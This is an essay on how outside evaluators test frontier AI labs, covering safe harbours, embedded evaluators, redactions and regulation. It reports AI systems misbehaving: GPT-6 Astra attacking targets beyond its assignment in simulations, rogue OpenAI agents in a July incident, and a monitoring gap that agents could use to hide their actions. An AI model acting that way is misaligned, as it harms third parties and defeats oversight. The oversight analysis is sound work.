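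Developers have shown that they can relax safeguards for outsiders. In August 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI published tests of each other's models, and both had relaxed some external safeguards for the tests, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models*. Anthropic found some "concerning behavior" in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially around misuse. OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude 4 models did less well when testers tried to get around their trained-in safeguards. Both companies tested models that were already public, so the exercise provided no evidence about withheld models.

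### Why outsiders see so little

Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. Some evaluators objected in an open letter, arguing that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess.

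Letting a developer choose its evaluators does more damage if the developer also controls what they publish. Suppose an evaluator recognises a dangerous model 90% of the time and wrongly flags a harmless one 10% of the time. If an outsider initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the model is dangerous, one report that finds no danger should lower that to about 3%. But suppose the developer hired five evaluators, whose errors are independent, and published only one such report. The outsider then knows only that at least one of the five found no danger. The chance of that for a dangerous model is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%, so the outsider's estimate should fall only to about 9%.

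She could correct for this if she knew about the other four reviews. It is therefore valuable for evaluators to have the right to disclose that they did a review and that the developer cut something from it, even if the details stay secret.

Confidentiality also limits who can check the evaluators. METR (2026) sorts what it learns into six levels, from public to internally siloed. At Anthropic, even METR researchers who work with the company on other projects cannot see the embedded team's work, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but mistakes that colleagues would have caught may go unnoticed.

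Cost also limits independent research. One long simulated network attack with Opus costs about $85, and Mythos Preview was roughly five times as expensive, so 100 attempts with it would cost around $42,500 at list price, a lot for a university group. METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, but AI companies have given it model access and free tokens, which it also uses for its own research and engineering, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. A company that disliked METR's conclusions could stop providing the access and tokens.

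### Safe harbours and flaw reports

Researchers can test a public model without an invitation, but they risk having their accounts closed. To find out whether a model will help with a crime, they usually have to ask it for that help, which may break the provider's rules.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes two protections for researchers. Under a *legal safe harbour*, a company promises not to sue over good-faith safety research that follows its disclosure rules. A *technical safe harbour* protects researchers' accounts, because a promise not to sue is little use to someone who loses her account halfway through a study. To provide this second protection, the company could let universities or another independent body vet applicants, or at least offer a fair appeal to anyone it suspends.

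*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and colleagues, 2025) calls for standard reports for AI flaws, disclosure programmes that cover more than ordinary security bugs, and a shared system for sending a report to every company affected. The same attack often works on several companies' models, so a researcher who tells only one of them may leave the others exposed. A standard format might also have made Amazon's June report on Fable 5 easier to assess.

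Developers have adopted parts of this. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for a universal bypass of its biology safeguards, but participants had to sign a non-disclosure agreement that let them share their findings only with the company. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program gives approved security testers something like a technical safe harbour, since Anthropic's classifiers no longer block their permitted work. However, the program covers only cybersecurity, and Anthropic decides who qualifies.

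Companies that sign the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models (2025) promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators who test in good faith. They also generally cannot delay publication of the findings for more than 30 business days. However, these protections help only researchers who already have access to a model.

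### The tests of GPT-6 Astra

AISI studied GPT-6 Astra before its release, with OpenAI's cybersecurity classifiers switched off. According to The Next Web, AISI found that in simulations the model sometimes attacked targets outside its assignment unprompted, and did so considerably more often than GPT-5.6 Sol.

The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, so someone testing it might never have seen this. The result also concerns what the model does without being asked, which a customer who intends no harm would want to know. It comes from simulations with a safeguard removed, so it does not estimate how often the product attacks anyone.

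AISI reported its findings on 28 September, 25 days after OpenAI began to release the model. OpenAI may have heard about the problem much earlier, but customers who started using Astra in early September could not take AISI's report into account. AISI is a government body and doesn't depend on OpenAI for money, but it needs OpenAI's cooperation to test a model before release.

### OpenAI's July incident

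For METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI gave access to two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) names them as Ajeya Cotra, Hjalmar Wijk and Ryan Greenblatt. Their 91-page report was the fullest account of the incident when it came out in August, according to *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* in The Indian Express. OpenAI set the terms of the investigation, allowing the investigators only a few days in its offices and limiting them to examining the week of the attack.

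That restriction on dates left out some of the most important questions. OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs weeks earlier, so a review of one week in July could explain how the agents behaved but not why the company had failed to stop them. OpenAI's own 38-page report covered the full two months, but in less depth.

The investigators also had far more records than three people could read, so they worked with help from AI models similar to those that had carried out the attack. Wijk said the AI analysis was "very credulous", often swayed by the rogue agents' reasoning. An outside team that relies on AI to read its evidence can therefore make the same mistakes as the developer's monitors, so it needs time to check samples by hand.

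METR and Redwood each had one researcher at OpenAI for a separate pilot from 21 July to 11 August. According to the Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the two could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but OpenAI employees accompanied them on site and their OpenAI-issued devices never left the building. They found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring.

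This is good evidence that outside access can improve safety, since two visitors found weaknesses in three weeks that the company's own staff apparently had missed. But the public learned much less than OpenAI did. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while METR and Redwood had agreed to publish only a broad summary, which OpenAI could redact. They could not independently disclose the redactions. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified the fixes.

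### What METR could say about Anthropic

METR has had more freedom to disagree with Anthropic in public. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the automated research section of Anthropic's February risk report, which argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little catastrophic risk by that route. METR had seen non-public material and concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its mid-July models had posed a low catastrophic risk, but METR thought those models might plausibly have crossed their early warning threshold by then.

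Alongside that review, METR published an estimate of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. It received internal data from the company over about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, and interviewed staff. It concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that much of the speedup came from AI's help.

Readers have to take much of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on trust. According to the report, Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could state its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had redacted material, and list the important evidence it could not discuss.

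Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's co-founders, defended the cuts in a post quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That is a reasonable argument for withholding methods of speeding up AI research, but it would be a poor reason to hide the false-positive rate of a tool that looks for software flaws, because a rival couldn't use that rate to build anything.

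Cotra (2026) raises a more basic objection to relying on evaluators' private judgement in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, which expresses her own views and was published before METR's November reports. She thinks it is premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing", because the science of how people might lose control of AI has no settled methods and companies rarely make claims precise enough to confirm or refute. If experts don't agree on what the evidence would have to look like, the public mostly learns from an evaluator's approval what that evaluator thinks. Other researchers need to see the evidence before they can argue about it.

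Cotra's objection applies less to hacking. A working exploit or a completed attack on a practice network is a clear result, and outsiders' disagreements are mostly about the test conditions, which evaluators can describe without revealing much.

### Pledges, codes and laws

In September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to bring in *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside a company with access like an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started. Six METR employees have office space, company hardware and about the same access as Anthropic's risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The team still has no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture.

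Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. It can require redactions in narrow categories, but METR can publicly object to them without revealing the redacted material. Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August report. It needs Anthropic's approval to publish, so it does not yet have independent research access.

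Clubic reports that Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. The differences are important because a bank cannot choose its regulator or dismiss its examiners, and the regulator can punish the bank.

| Commitment | Legal force | Progress by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | A voluntary pledge, though the evaluators have signed binding agreements | METR's team at work since October; SecureBio and Accenture at an earlier stage |
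| OpenAI's embedded evaluators | A voluntary pledge | A pilot in the summer, before the pledge; contracts still unfinished in October |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Signed in September; companies promised to work with an outside auditor or evaluator |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary to sign, but it helps companies show compliance with binding duties in the EU's AI Act | Published in July 2025; the Act's duties for these models began that August |

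McCandlish says the work behind METR's November reports began well before the embedded programme and is separate from it, so the reports are not the first results of Anthropic's September pledge. OpenAI's pilot also took place before the company made its promise, and the summary came out on 22 October.

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. In October, OpenAI dismissed three people who it said had broken its rules on sensitive company information. Two of them believe they lost their jobs because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Whoever is right, the dismissals may make other employees hesitate to answer evaluators' questions.

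The EU code asks signatories to use independent outside evaluators for models that pose systemic risks. It makes exceptions if a model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the company cannot find a qualified evaluator. The second exception could matter in practice, because few organisations can do this work and several of them are already busy at Anthropic and OpenAI.

American legislators have also taken up outside audits, in Illinois with SB 315 and in California with AB 1405. The California bill, as introduced in 2025, would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and let people report auditors' misconduct. A public register would make conflicts of interest like Accenture's easier to spot, but would not by itself oblige developers to show auditors anything. In Congress, Suhas Subramanyam, a Democrat from Virginia, is co-sponsoring the proposed FRONTIER Act. After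 the July incident, he complained that he could not tell whether it was unprecedented, because companies report such events only voluntarily.

### What outside researchers can replace

Independent researchers could settle much of the dispute over whether a withheld model is dangerous. Critics of the Mythos Preview announcement asked how often the model reported flaws in sound code. An evaluator could run it on 1,000 functions that experts had already checked. A model with a 5% false-alarm rate would flag about 50, and one with a 0.1% rate would flag about one, so even this small test would tell them apart. The evaluator could publish the result the same week without exposing an unpatched flaw. She could also make the fair comparison with other companies' models that was missing in April.

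A few well-chosen teams are enough to establish how dangerous a model is, provided that at least one of them can publish without approval. The public doesn't need access to a model to learn how well it can hack. AISI's tests of Mythos Preview in April did more to establish the danger than a general release would have, without giving anyone a tool for attacks.

Researchers can't replace the defenders who would have used the model on their own systems. Anthropic says Mythos Preview helped one bank in Project Glasswing detect and stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after a criminal broke into a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. An evaluator at Anthropic's offices would not have been watching that bank's payments. Six METR employees also could not work through hundreds of open-source projects, even if that were their job. Maintainers need the model itself, or someone who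 will use it for them, rather than a report confirming that it is powerful.

What people lose when they are denied access to a model depends on the kind of danger it poses. Just Security points out that giving defenders early access works unusually well for hacking, because people can use the ability to find flaws almost as readily to fix them as to exploit them. People left out of a cybersecurity programme therefore lose a tool as well as information. If a developer withholds a model because it might help someone make a virus, most of the people left out could not use it for a comparable defence. Independent review can replace more of what they lose, as long as the reviewers include the vaccine and biosecurity researchers who could use the model.
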